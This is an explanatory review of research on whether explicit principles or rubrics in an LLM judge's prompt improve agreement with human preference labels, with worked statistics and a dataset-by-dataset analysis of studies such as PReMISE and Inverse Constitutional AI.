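# Do explicit principles help an LLM judge predict human preferences, and why does the gain depend on the dataset?

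## How the gain from explicit principles is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess answers from other models or from people. Developers use such judges to rank models, filter training data and supply the reward in training, because paying people to read every answer is slow and expensive. The simplest prompt asks only which of two answers is better. A longer prompt adds principles, which are general statements of what makes an answer good, like those in the constitutions and model specifications that AI companies publish. The principles seem likely to bring the judge's choices closer to people's choices. Researchers can test this by counting how often the two agree with and without the principles, though these counts can be misleading.

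### One pair, judged twice

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer an annotator, a person whose job is to compare answers, preferred. For example, a shop's chatbot is given a prompt containing the returns policy, which allows 30 days for electronics, and a customer's question about returning headphones bought six weeks ago. Answer A is warm and fluent, but it gives the return window as 60 days and lists the steps for sending the headphones back. Answer B says in two sentences that six weeks is past the 30-day limit and that the manufacturer's warranty may still apply. The annotator preferred B.

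Suppose the unaided judge, instructed only to pick the better answer in the pair, picks A. The same model then judges the pair again with a short rubric in its prompt, which requires that claims about the policy match the policy text and that the answer state which cases the policy does not cover. This rubric-guided judge picks B, which matches the label.

The invented 60-day window is an example from *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) of how a rubric's wording matters. A judge can give the invented window a high score if the rubric asks only for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. Each of the two lines in the example is a criterion, which a judge can check separately, and the rubric is the whole list of criteria. Some rubrics come from labelled pairs and others from a description of the task.

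The same rubric can also make the judge's predictions worse. For example, an annotator comparing two birthday toasts might prefer the one with a made-up anecdote. Without the rubric, the judge might pick that toast too, but a rule against unsupported claims may lead it to choose the duller one.

### Fixed minus broken

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer labeled as preferred. The gain is the rubric-guided judge's accuracy minus the unaided judge's on the same pairs. A pair is *fixed* if the unaided judge gets it wrong and the rubric-guided judge gets it right, as with the headphones, and *broken* if the reverse happens, as with the toast. On the remaining pairs, both judges are right or both are wrong.

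Let *n* be the number of pairs, *f* the number fixed, *b* the number broken and *r* the number that both judges get right. The unaided accuracy is (*r* + *b*)/*n* and the rubric-guided accuracy is (*r* + *f*)/*n*. Subtracting removes *r*:

gain = (*f* − *b*)/*n*

If every verdict is A or B, with no ties, each verdict that the rubric changes either fixes a pair or breaks one, so *f* + *b* is the number of changed verdicts. The labels affect only how many of those changes count as fixes. If *c* is the share of verdicts that change and *h* is the share of those changes that match the labelled answer, the gain equals *c*(2*h* − 1). The gain is therefore small when even a sensible rubric rarely changes a verdict, and it is zero when only half the changes match the label, however many there are.

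Two rubrics tested on 1,000 pairs can therefore show the same gain and deserve very different amounts of trust.

| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs fixed | 90 | 190 |
| Pairs broken | 60 | 160 |
| Changed verdicts that land on the label | 60% | 54% |
| Gain | 3 points | 3 points |
| Paired test, *z* | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 0.6 to 5.4 points | −0.7 to 6.7 points |

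The table uses McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two yes-or-no results on the same items. It uses only the pairs on which the judges disagree. If the rubric had no value, each changed verdict would be equally likely to count toward *f* or *b*, and the two totals would typically differ by about the square root of their sum. The test statistic is therefore *z* = (*f* − *b*)/√(*f* + *b*), which is 30/√150 ≈ 2.45 for the first rubric and 30/√350 ≈ 1.60 for the second. By convention, a result counts as more than noise when *z* exceeds 1.96, so only the first rubric's result does. A rubric with no value that changed 350 verdicts would produce a gap of at least 30, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

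Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples hides this distinction. With accuracies of 65% and 68%, the unpaired test gives a *z* of 1.4 for both rubrics. Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that, across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many test items as the paired one.

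A comparison can also pass 1.96 once with a test set that is too small to detect the gain reliably. Under the formula that Kotawala uses, an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain requires about 1,300 pairs for a rubric like the first and about 3,000 for one like the second. Published comparisons often use fewer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested prompting strategies on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preference labels, and reports that the smallest effect a sample of that size can reliably detect is 4 to 5 points. A finding of "no significant gain" from 400 pairs is therefore compatible with a real gain of 3 points.

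Judges sometimes abstain or return output that the scoring program cannot read, and then the two accuracies being compared rest on different pairs. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) runs the McNemar test only on pairs that both judges scored. Missing verdicts can have a large effect. In the experiments of Roy and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 with no rubric reached 69.3% on the HelpSteer3 dataset when the prompt asked for a plain verdict, but 48.4% under a structured template designed for scoring rubric items. The paper notes that few outputs were readable in the second case. Subtracting the lower figure from a rubric-guided accuracy would attribute to the rubric about 20 points that come from the output format.

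### The ceiling that disagreement sets

People disagree about which answer is better, so even an ideal judge would match fewer than 100% of the labels. Suppose that on every pair, four in five annotators would choose the same answer, and each label records one annotator's choice. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would then score 80%, while two annotators picked at random would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A judge that matches the labels more often than annotators match one another may therefore just be better at predicting the majority's choice, without detecting anything the annotators missed. Using the majority vote of three annotators as the label would raise the maximum expected score in this example to about 90%.

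The ceiling varies widely between datasets. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) estimated it by comparing single raters with the pooled ratings of all raters. The datasets contain ratings and categories rather than preference pairs, and the figures are values of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Single raters reached 0.88 on the Persona Chat conversations, 0.58 on the Topical Chat conversations, and only 0.27 on DICES-990, which collects judgements of whether a conversation is safe.

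In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants each chose the better argument in 10 pairs drawn from a pool of 50. An LLM judge matched the participants' majority on 72.0% of pairs. The study also left out one participant at a time and compared how closely that person and the judge each agreed with the remaining participants. The judge agreed at least as closely as the person 84.1% of the time. This makes 72% a respectable score on that material, and it leaves a rubric less room for improvement than the full 28 points.

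Disagreement among annotators also shrinks the measured gain. Suppose labels differ from the majority's choice on a share *e* of pairs, independently of what the judge does. When the rubric changes the judge's verdict on one of these pairs, a fixed pair is counted as broken or the reverse, so the measured gain is (1 − 2*e*) times the gain against the majority's choices. If *e* is 20%, a rubric that raises the judge's agreement with the majority by 5 points shows a gain of 3 points. The number of changed verdicts stays the same, so *z* falls too. The same rubric and judge can therefore show different gains on two datasets because the annotators of one were less consistent.

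### Answer order and repeated verdicts

Some judges favour an answer because of its position, which is called position bias. Researchers can check for it by showing the judge each pair again with the answers swapped. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with judges from four families of open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed. A judge that chose at random would reverse on half the pairs, so a rate above 50% means that the order of the answers influenced the verdicts.

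Other judges do much better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen 3 4B, a small model, kept its verdict 83.4% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, and 91.3% of the time when it reasoned before answering. Soumik found almost no position bias in five larger models, whose net lean towards the first slot never exceeded 0.04, where 1 means always choosing it. But that test used pairs of identical answers and allowed a tie, which probably makes it easier to pass than one that compares different answers of similar quality.

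Position bias distorts the measured gain whenever a rubric changes how strongly the judge favours the first or second answer. If the preferred answer comes first in 60 of 100 pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 60%. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes that advantage. A study has to apply the same rule for conflicting verdicts to the judge with the rubric and the judge without it. Soumik recorded a tie when the two orders disagreed, and this step alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human labels by 4.7 points. The same study combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and order swapping in one strategy, so the 11.5 points that Claude Sonnet 4 gained cannot be attributed to the rubric.

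Verdicts also vary between runs when the order is fixed. Roy and colleagues resampled verdicts that one of their rubric-guided judges had got wrong in a single run, and about 60% came out right with no change to the rubric. They resampled only the wrong verdicts, and some of the right ones would presumably have flipped too, so the 60% is better evidence of instability than of lost accuracy. To reduce the instability, they took the majority verdict of five runs.

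This kind of instability adds roughly equal numbers of fixed and broken pairs. The second rubric in the table could be the first rubric applied by a less consistent judge, with another 100 pairs flipped each way by chance. The gain would be the same, but the evidence for it would be much weaker. Majority voting removes some of this noise, but not a bias that every run shares. Even using different models may not help much with that bias, since *LLMAdBench* (2026), which pooled eight LLM judges, warns that additional judges do not necessarily add independent measurements.

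### Why the test pairs must be new

A held-out pair is one that nobody used to write, learn or choose the principles. Such pairs are most clearly needed when the principles come from labelled data, because a rubric can pick up chance features of the pairs it was drawn from. Roy and colleagues therefore extracted their rubrics from 1,000 pairs of each dataset and tested them on up to 3,000 others. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tunes a policy for when to trust a judge, rather than a set of principles, and separates its data more strictly. Its held-out set shares no source question with its pilot set, which matters because one question can supply several pairs.

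Choosing the best-scoring of several finished rubrics also inflates the measured gain, even if their writers never saw the test pairs. If 20 worthless rubrics each change 150 of 1,000 verdicts at random, each rubric's gain varies around zero with a standard deviation of √150/1,000, or 1.2 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show an average gain of about 2.3 points, which will disappear on new pairs. A study can either choose the best rubric on one set of pairs and report its accuracy on another, or require stronger evidence for each rubric. Soumik did the latter for 20 combinations of model and strategy. Five passed the ordinary 5% threshold, and no more than three remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

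Hand-written rubrics can also be fitted to the benchmark they are tested on. Jayarao and colleagues curated a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, and then measured accuracy on the same benchmark. Knowing what each subset tests may have shaped the rubrics, so the results are weaker evidence about principles meant for unseen prompts.

### Labels from people, from models and from correctness checks

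These calculations take the labels as given, but datasets described as preference data get their labels in different ways. In MT-Bench and HelpSteer3, people chose between the answers. In UltraFeedback, a language model supplied the feedback, although Roy and colleagues include it among their sources of human-preference data. In JudgeBench, one answer is demonstrably right and the other wrong, so taste matters little and the ceiling is near 100%.

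The meaning of a 3-point gain depends on where the labels come from. With human labels, the rubric has made the judge agree more often with people's choices. With model labels, it has made the judge agree more often with another model. With correctness labels, it has helped the judge pick the right answer more often, which people may or may not have preferred. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports agreement with the labels, rather than accuracy against verified truth, where their origin is undocumented.

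The origin of the labels may also affect how much a rubric can improve accuracy. In tests by Roy and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, giving a plain verdict without a rubric, matched 82.0% of the UltraFeedback labels, against 56.9% to 69.3% on the three other datasets. This could be because models readily agree with labels from other models, or because the UltraFeedback pairs are easier. The accuracies alone are not enough to tell which.

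## Measured gains on general preference datasets

On general collections of preference pairs, adding a rubric has so far changed LLM judges' accuracy very little. The fullest evidence comes from the PReMISE study, in which Roy and colleagues ran the same judges with and without a rubric on four datasets. The best rubric from their own method changed a judge's average accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.8 points, depending on the judge and the prompt. The 3.6-point rise reported in their abstract is relative to another rubric, rather than to the same judge without a rubric.

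### The PReMISE comparison

People labeled three of the four datasets. HH-RLHF contains comparisons of assistant answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, HelpSteer3 covers many tasks and languages, and Arena-Expert-5K is the expert subset of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The fourth, UltraFeedback, was labeled by a model.

Roy and colleagues tested each rubric on held-out pairs from the dataset it was written for, which should favour the rubric. Four existing methods (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ) learn principles from labelled pairs, and AgentEval writes criteria from a description of the task. PReMISE adds two rubrics of about 20 criteria each. The *discovered* rubric contains criteria on which paired answers often differ, and the *repaired* rubric keeps only those on which the preferred answer usually scores higher.

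The judges were DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion), and Qwen3-32B (32 billion). With the direct prompt, the judge reads the whole rubric and names the better answer. With the per-criterion prompt, it scores each criterion before naming the better answer.

Averaged across all judges, prompts and datasets, accuracy ranges from 65.0% with the discovered rubric to 68.7% with Auto-Rubric. These averages rank the rubrics, but to tell whether any of them helps, we also need the judge's accuracy without a rubric under the same prompt, which Roy and colleagues give in an appendix. The table below subtracts this baseline from each rubric's average over the four datasets.

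| | DeepSeek-V3, direct | Kimi K2.5, direct | Qwen3-32B, direct | Kimi K2.5, per-criterion | Qwen3-32B, per-criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (%) | 67.8 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
| Gain: PReMISE, repaired | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Gain: Auto-Rubric | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Gain: AutoRule | +0.6 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Gain: CritiQ | +0.1 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
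| Gain: AgentEval | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gain: Inverse CAI | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| Gain: PReMISE, discovered | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.8 | −4.5 | −5.7 |

Only six of the 35 gains are positive, and four are zero. The unaided judges average 68.7% over these five columns. Auto-Rubric matches that average, and every other rubric falls below it. The repaired PReMISE rubric is 0.3 points lower, and the discovered one is 3.6 points lower.

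The table omits DeepSeek-V3 under the per-criterion prompt because few of its unaided verdicts were readable on HelpSteer3 and Arena-Expert-5K. Including it would lower the unaided average to 67.1% and make six of the seven rubrics seem to help. On the two datasets where the comparison is usable, the repaired rubric lowered the score by 0.4 points (HH-RLHF) and raised it by 1.8 points (UltraFeedback).

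The 3.6-point rise in the abstract is the difference between the discovered rubric and the repaired one, and most of it comes from UltraFeedback. On that dataset, the judges scored between 8.5 and 17.4 points lower with the discovered rubric than with no rubric. The repair recovered an average of about 10.6 points there, and between 1 and 2 points on each of the other datasets. A paired bootstrap, which resamples the test pairs to estimate uncertainty, puts the repair's overall benefit at 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.6. The repair therefore clearly improved the rubric, but the judges did only about as well with it as with no rubric.

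### Gains by dataset and judge

Rubrics could reliably help on one dataset even if the averages don't show it, so the next table breaks down the results by dataset. It covers only the direct prompt, because no other prompt has usable baselines for all three judges. The last two columns cover six rubrics and exclude the discovered PReMISE rubric because the repaired one replaces it.

| Dataset | Judge | Unaided accuracy (%) | Gain, repaired PReMISE | Average gain, six rubrics | Lowest to highest gain |
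|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.1 to +1.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Kimi K2.5 | 63.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.9 to +1.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-32B | 61.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.6 to +1.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 to +0.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | Kimi K2.5 | 73.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −1.2 to +0.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-32B | 66.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −2.3 to −0.5 |
| Arena-Expert-5K | DeepSeek-V3 | 56.9 | +1.6 | +0.5 | −0.9 to +1.6 |
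| Arena-Expert-5K | Kimi K2.5 | 61.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 to +0.1 |
| Arena-Expert-5K | Qwen3-32B | 56.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 | −0.4 to +2.8 |
| UltraFeedback | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.2 to +0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Kimi K2.5 | 83.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.8 to +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | −2.8 | −1.6 | −3.3 to 0.0 |

With every judge, rubrics helped slightly on HH-RLHF and hurt slightly on UltraFeedback. But this pattern doesn't hold under the per-criterion prompt, where the average change on HH-RLHF drops to −0.4 points for DeepSeek-V3, −1.4 for Kimi K2.5 and +0.1 for Qwen3-32B.

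Auto-Rubric shows the most consistent dependence on the dataset. In every usable comparison, under both prompts, it raised accuracy on HH-RLHF (by 0.3 to 1.8 points) and on Arena-Expert-5K (by 0.1 to 1.5), and lowered it on HelpSteer3 (by 0.4 to 2.7). These comparisons share test pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Auto-Rubric's average gain may also be near zero because its criteria rarely apply. On UltraFeedback, fewer than one of its 20 criteria applies to a typical prompt, so the judge mostly decides without them.

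Few of the entries in the table would pass a significance test. If a rubric changes 10% of the verdicts on 3,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the gain is about ±1.1 points, and if it changes 20%, the margin is about ±1.6. Pooling the four datasets narrows the margin to between ±0.6 and ±0.8. DeepSeek-V3's average gain of 0.8 points with the repaired rubric is therefore of borderline significance, and it is also the highest of the 21 averages under the direct prompt. The 1.7 points that Qwen3-32B lost under the per-criterion prompt are harder to attribute to chance.

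Roy and colleagues list the Qwen3-32B result among their study's limitations and suggest that a judge needs enough capacity to use a rubric meaningfully. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, since all seven rubrics lowered this judge's average accuracy under the per-criterion prompt. But capacity alone does not explain the results, because Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three judges, gained less than DeepSeek-V3.

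The Qwen3-32B results also show that the effect of a change in prompt format can easily be mistaken for a gain from the criteria. Without any rubric, the model's accuracy was 66.4% with the direct prompt and 68.7% with the per-criterion prompt. With AgentEval's criteria and the per-criterion prompt, it was 68.1%, which is 1.7 points above the direct baseline but 0.6 points below the baseline in the same format.

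### What the criterion scores can predict

A rubric might contain useful information that the judge fails to combine into a good verdict. To test for this, Roy and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 score both answers in each pair from 0 to 10 on every criterion, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the score differences. They used 1,000 pairs per dataset and five-fold cross-validation.

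The table shows results for the discovered PReMISE rubric alongside DeepSeek-V3's accuracy under the direct prompt. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how closely the scores of three judges (DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-235B) agree. An alpha of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Regression on criterion scores (%) | Judge with the same rubric (%) | Unaided judge (%) | Agreement between judges (alpha) |
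|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80.4 | 73.4 | 82.0 | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer3 | 66.5 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 0.63 |
| Arena-Expert-5K | 60.8 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 0.30 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.1 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 0.72 |

The regression and the judges used different samples, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but the 7-point gap on UltraFeedback is too large to dismiss as a sampling difference. The regression can give a criterion a negative weight when preferred answers tend to score low on it, while a judge with the rubric in its prompt treats each criterion as describing a good answer. The discovered criteria evidently carried information about the labels, though on some of them higher scores tended to go with the rejected answer. This is consistent with the success of the repair, which drops criteria that do not favour the preferred answer.

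A model produced the UltraFeedback labels, so the 80% accuracy on that dataset is no evidence that the procedure predicts human preferences. On the three datasets with human labels, the same procedure reaches only 58% to 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The high figure also depends little on PReMISE's particular criteria. AgentEval's four criteria, written without access to any labels, reach 79.9% on UltraFeedback and 59.5% on HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was the easiest dataset to predict for every rubric that Roy and colleagues tested this way.

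### Judges that agree with one another

On HH-RLHF, the judges agreed with one another more closely than on any other dataset, but their scores predicted the labels least accurately. DeepSeek-V3's judgments were also most consistent there. When it judged each pair five times with the discovered rubric, at least one run disagreed with the majority on 10.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 34.3% on UltraFeedback. AgentEval's criteria also combined high agreement with weak prediction on HH-RLHF, with an alpha of 0.81 and a regression accuracy below 60%.

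The criteria were therefore clear enough for different models to apply in much the same way, but the annotators' choices followed them only loosely. The annotators may have cared about things that the criteria leave out, or they may have disagreed so much among themselves that no rubric could predict their labels well. Accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed between 57.3% and 65.0% across all judges and prompts, with any rubric or none, and this narrow range supports the second explanation at least in part. However, similar models could share blind spots, so a test of the annotators' own consistency would be better evidence.

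Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve rubrics by reducing disagreement between judges. They split each rubric into smaller criteria, found the ones on which a panel of five judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite only those, without using human labels. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the judges became more consistent, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The difference in Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

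Han and Kim wrote down their hypotheses in advance, which makes the null result more credible. On their two other datasets, which cover health answers and conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet their threshold. They also edited some uncontested criteria as a control. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after the edits to contested criteria than after the control edits, though none of these differences was statistically clear. All six conditions used a rubric, so the experiment tests the effect of clearer wording but can't show whether the original rubrics helped.

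Roy and colleagues saw a similar result when they rewrote the discovered rubric to make it harder to exploit. The share of exploitative answers that earned high scores fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while preference accuracy stayed almost the same, at 64.9% compared with 65.0%.

### Earlier evidence on detailed instructions

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) had already found that written detail had a weak effect in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They tested increasingly detailed prompts on eight datasets with human ratings, covering 34 qualities such as fluency, logic and surprise. With the shortest prompt, the judge scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A longer prompt named the quality to assess, and the longest also defined it and described what earned each score. Those descriptions came from the guidelines written for the human annotators.

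The outcome was the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Differences in this correlation can't be converted into percentage-point gains in preference accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.414 with the general prompt, 0.468 when the prompt named the quality being scored, and 0.469 with the full rubric. Across the six models tested on all three prompts, the averages were 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36, respectively.

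Most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement therefore came from a single word or phrase naming the quality to be scored. Without it, the judge is asked about overall quality even when the human score it must match is for, say, coherence. The name identifies what the annotators scored but doesn't explain what makes an answer good, and adding that explanation contributed 0.001.

Weaker models gained more from the explanation. The correlation for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.294 to 0.352 when the full rubric replaced the name, and Mistral's rose from 0.259 to 0.311. Phi-3 Medium's fell from 0.367 to 0.334. The effect also varied by dataset, from a rise of 0.067 on one collection of stories to a fall of 0.014 on summaries of opinions.

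Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts without any instructions, using only perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is according to a model. For qualities that concern the writing itself, perplexity correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. Some of the agreement between LLM judges and people may therefore arise because both rate familiar, fluent text higher, which a judge can do without a rubric. The models in these tests are several generations old, but the PReMISE results show that newer judges also gain little.

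### A rubric compared with other additions to the prompt

Jayarao and colleagues (2025) found larger gains on RewardBench when they tested three small Qwen 3 models as judges. They compared a rubric against other aids: labelled examples, a reference answer from a stronger model, combining repeated runs, and letting the judge reason before it answered. The judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the change in accuracy from the plain prompt, averaged over the benchmark's four categories.

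| Addition | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model | Computation, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.9 | 1.3 times |
| Seven labelled examples | +4.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 | 8.2 times |
| Reference answer | −1.3 | +3.3 | +6.2 | 1.4 times |
| Combining repeated runs | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 3 times |
| Reasoning before the verdict | +10.1 | +10.3 | +10.5 | 1.8 times |

For the 4B model, the rubric helped slightly more than seven labelled examples did, with about a sixth of the computation. Reasoning helped all three models far more than a rubric did, with a modest increase in computation. The rubric results come from judges that answered without reasoning, so they do not show how much a rubric would help a judge that already reasons.

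Much of the rubric's benefit came from the Safety category, where the judge must often recognise a proper refusal. The rubric raised accuracy there from 84.2% to 95.3% for the 4B model and from 71.6% to 84.5% for the 1.7B model. Their gains across the other three categories averaged 2.8 and 0.5 points, respectively. The rubric lowered the 4B model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 95.1% to 93.2% and the smallest model's accuracy on Safety by 3.8 points.

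These results suggest that small judges can also use rubrics effectively. The 4B model, with an eighth of Qwen3-32B's parameters, gained nearly 5 points, while Qwen3-32B lost accuracy with most of the rubrics in the PReMISE grid. Differences between the rubrics could explain this. The 4B model had a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, with criteria chosen for that kind of pair, whereas most of the PReMISE rubrics were applied to every prompt in a mixed dataset.

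### Recent studies without an unaided judge

Some newer studies report large improvements from better rubrics but don't measure the gain over using no rubric. In *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt and revised it over several rounds. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each answer against the criteria, and the answer that met more of them won. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 79.2% with the revised rubrics and 71.1% in a condition called "Direct".

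Despite its name, the Direct condition also uses a rubric, which the model writes in a single pass. The 8-point difference therefore shows that revision produced better rubrics, but not that GPT-4.1-mini did better with them than it would have if simply asked which answer was better. The PReMISE repair also had a clear benefit over a weaker rubric, but none over the unaided judge.

A negative result from legal grading has a different problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys compared answers in pairs and also scored them with a rubric. The attorneys recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely did so with the rubric. GPT-5.4 also came closer to the attorneys' orderings when it compared pairs than when it used the rubric.

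That comparison changes two things at once, because the judge receives a rubric and also scores answers one at a time instead of choosing between them. The change in format may have caused the worse result. The same review cites work on US exams in which a judge that compared pairs using the rubric did about as well as one that used it to score single answers. To isolate the rubric's effect, a test must keep the format fixed and change only the rubric, as the PReMISE grid does. *RubricBench* (2026) also includes judges with no rubric, a model-written rubric and a human-written rubric.

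## Why principles add little when the judge already agrees with the annotators

Rubrics may add so little on general datasets because the judge already has most of the information a rubric would provide. Developers train chatbot models on people's choices between answers, so a model later used as a judge has learned much of what a typical annotator prefers. A principle such as "choose the answer that addresses the question" changes few verdicts because the judge already does this without being told.

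A principle can even describe the annotators correctly and still lower accuracy. Suppose that it decides the verdict on a share *v* of the pairs. On those pairs, let *q* be the share where it points to the labelled answer, and *a* the share that the unaided judge gets right. Then

gain = *v*(*q* − *a*)

A principle that decides 20% of the pairs and is right on 70% of them raises the judge's overall accuracy by 2 points if the unaided judge would have been right on 60% of those pairs, but lowers it by 2 points if the unaided judge would have been right on 80%. The better the judge already predicts the annotators, the more accurate a principle has to be to help.

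New information also has no effect unless the judge uses it, and small judges often don't. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote two responses to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then checked each response against the criterion, and its verdict reversed between the two in only 37.7% of cases. Some of the failures may have occurred because Mistral-7B, also a small model, wrote responses that didn't clearly satisfy or violate the criterion.

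### Labels that match, ignore or oppose the judge's preferences

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of prior agreement by changing the labels. Its method, which appears as Inverse CAI in the PReMISE comparison, has a model propose principles that could explain labelled pairs and keeps those that best reproduce the labels.

They first built three synthetic sets of 30 pairs, each based on three rules. In the first set, the labels favour truthful, helpful and polite answers, as the model does. The second set reverses those labels. The third favours cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream, matters on which the model should have no strong preference.

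The main experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs. Four people labelled each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. Findeis and colleagues learned principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others, once with the original labels and once with every label flipped. A larger experiment with flipped labels used half of the 648 pairs for learning and the other half for testing. The table gives averages over six runs.

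| Pairs | Labels | Judge | Unaided accuracy (%) | With principles (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Agree with the model | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100.0 | 92.2 | −7.8 |
| Synthetic | Unrelated | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8 | 86.7 | +48.9 |
| Synthetic | Oppose the model | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0 | 84.4 | +84.4 |
| AlpacaEval | Original | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9 | 67.4 | +2.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Original | GPT-4o | 72.6 | 68.5 | −4.1 |
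| AlpacaEval | Flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9 | 39.5 | +3.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Flipped | GPT-4o | 26.9 | 66.4 | +39.5 |
| AlpacaEval, larger run | Flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.8 | 54.2 | +8.4 |
| AlpacaEval, larger run | Flipped | GPT-4o | 33.8 | 61.5 | +27.7 |

The unaided judge's initial accuracy largely determined the synthetic results. Any changed verdict was an error when the judge had started with all 30 pairs right, and a correction when it had started with all 30 wrong. In the first case, it got a little over two pairs wrong on average after being given the principles. Because the principles came from the same 30 pairs, these results show that GPT-3.5-Turbo can follow a rubric fitted to the labels, but not that the rubric would predict new labels.

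On the 65 held-out AlpacaEval test pairs with the original labels, principles led GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge about two more pairs correctly on average, and GPT-4o about three fewer. Neither change is distinguishable from noise. The six runs probably share most of their test pairs, because GPT-4o's accuracy without principles had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points between runs, whereas fresh samples of 65 pairs would give about 5. Averaging the runs therefore reduces the noise less than it seems to. The two judges also used different prompt templates, which could explain part of such small differences.

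With flipped labels, GPT-4o's gain is far too large for noise or prompt format to explain. GPT-4o's best list of principles also raised Claude 3 Opus from 24.2% to 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku from 36.9% to 59.7%. GPT-3.5-Turbo used the same GPT-4o-written principles in the smaller run but stayed below 50%, and it finished just above 50% in the larger run. The principles contained usable information in both cases, so the difference must lie in how well each judge acted on principles that contradicted its own preferences.

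### Why a short list can make a good judge worse

If GPT-4o's loss on the original labels is real, it may be because the judge concentrated on the list of principles even where its unaided judgement would have been more nuanced, as Findeis and colleagues suggest. Their lists typically contained five principles of about ten words each, which can't capture everything a model has learned from many human choices.

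For example, annotators might usually prefer the more detailed answer, and this preference might become a learned principle. A user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. One model replies "No, it's closed on Mondays", and another adds three paragraphs about the building. The judge has already learned both the general preference for detail and the exception for simple questions, so it picks the short reply on its own, but it may pick the long one if the principle is in its prompt.

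Principles do not have to be badly learned to produce this pattern. Findeis and colleagues also tested an adaptation of PopAlign, which has the judge write new principles for every pair without seeing labels. With the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o scored 69% this way, again below its unaided 72.6%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67.2%, again above its unaided 64.9%. A stronger judge may lose more accuracy when it reduces its judgement to a few explicit sentences, although these differences also amount to only two or three pairs. With flipped labels, GPT-4o scored only 30% using PopAlign, as expected when the judge writes principles from its own preferences.

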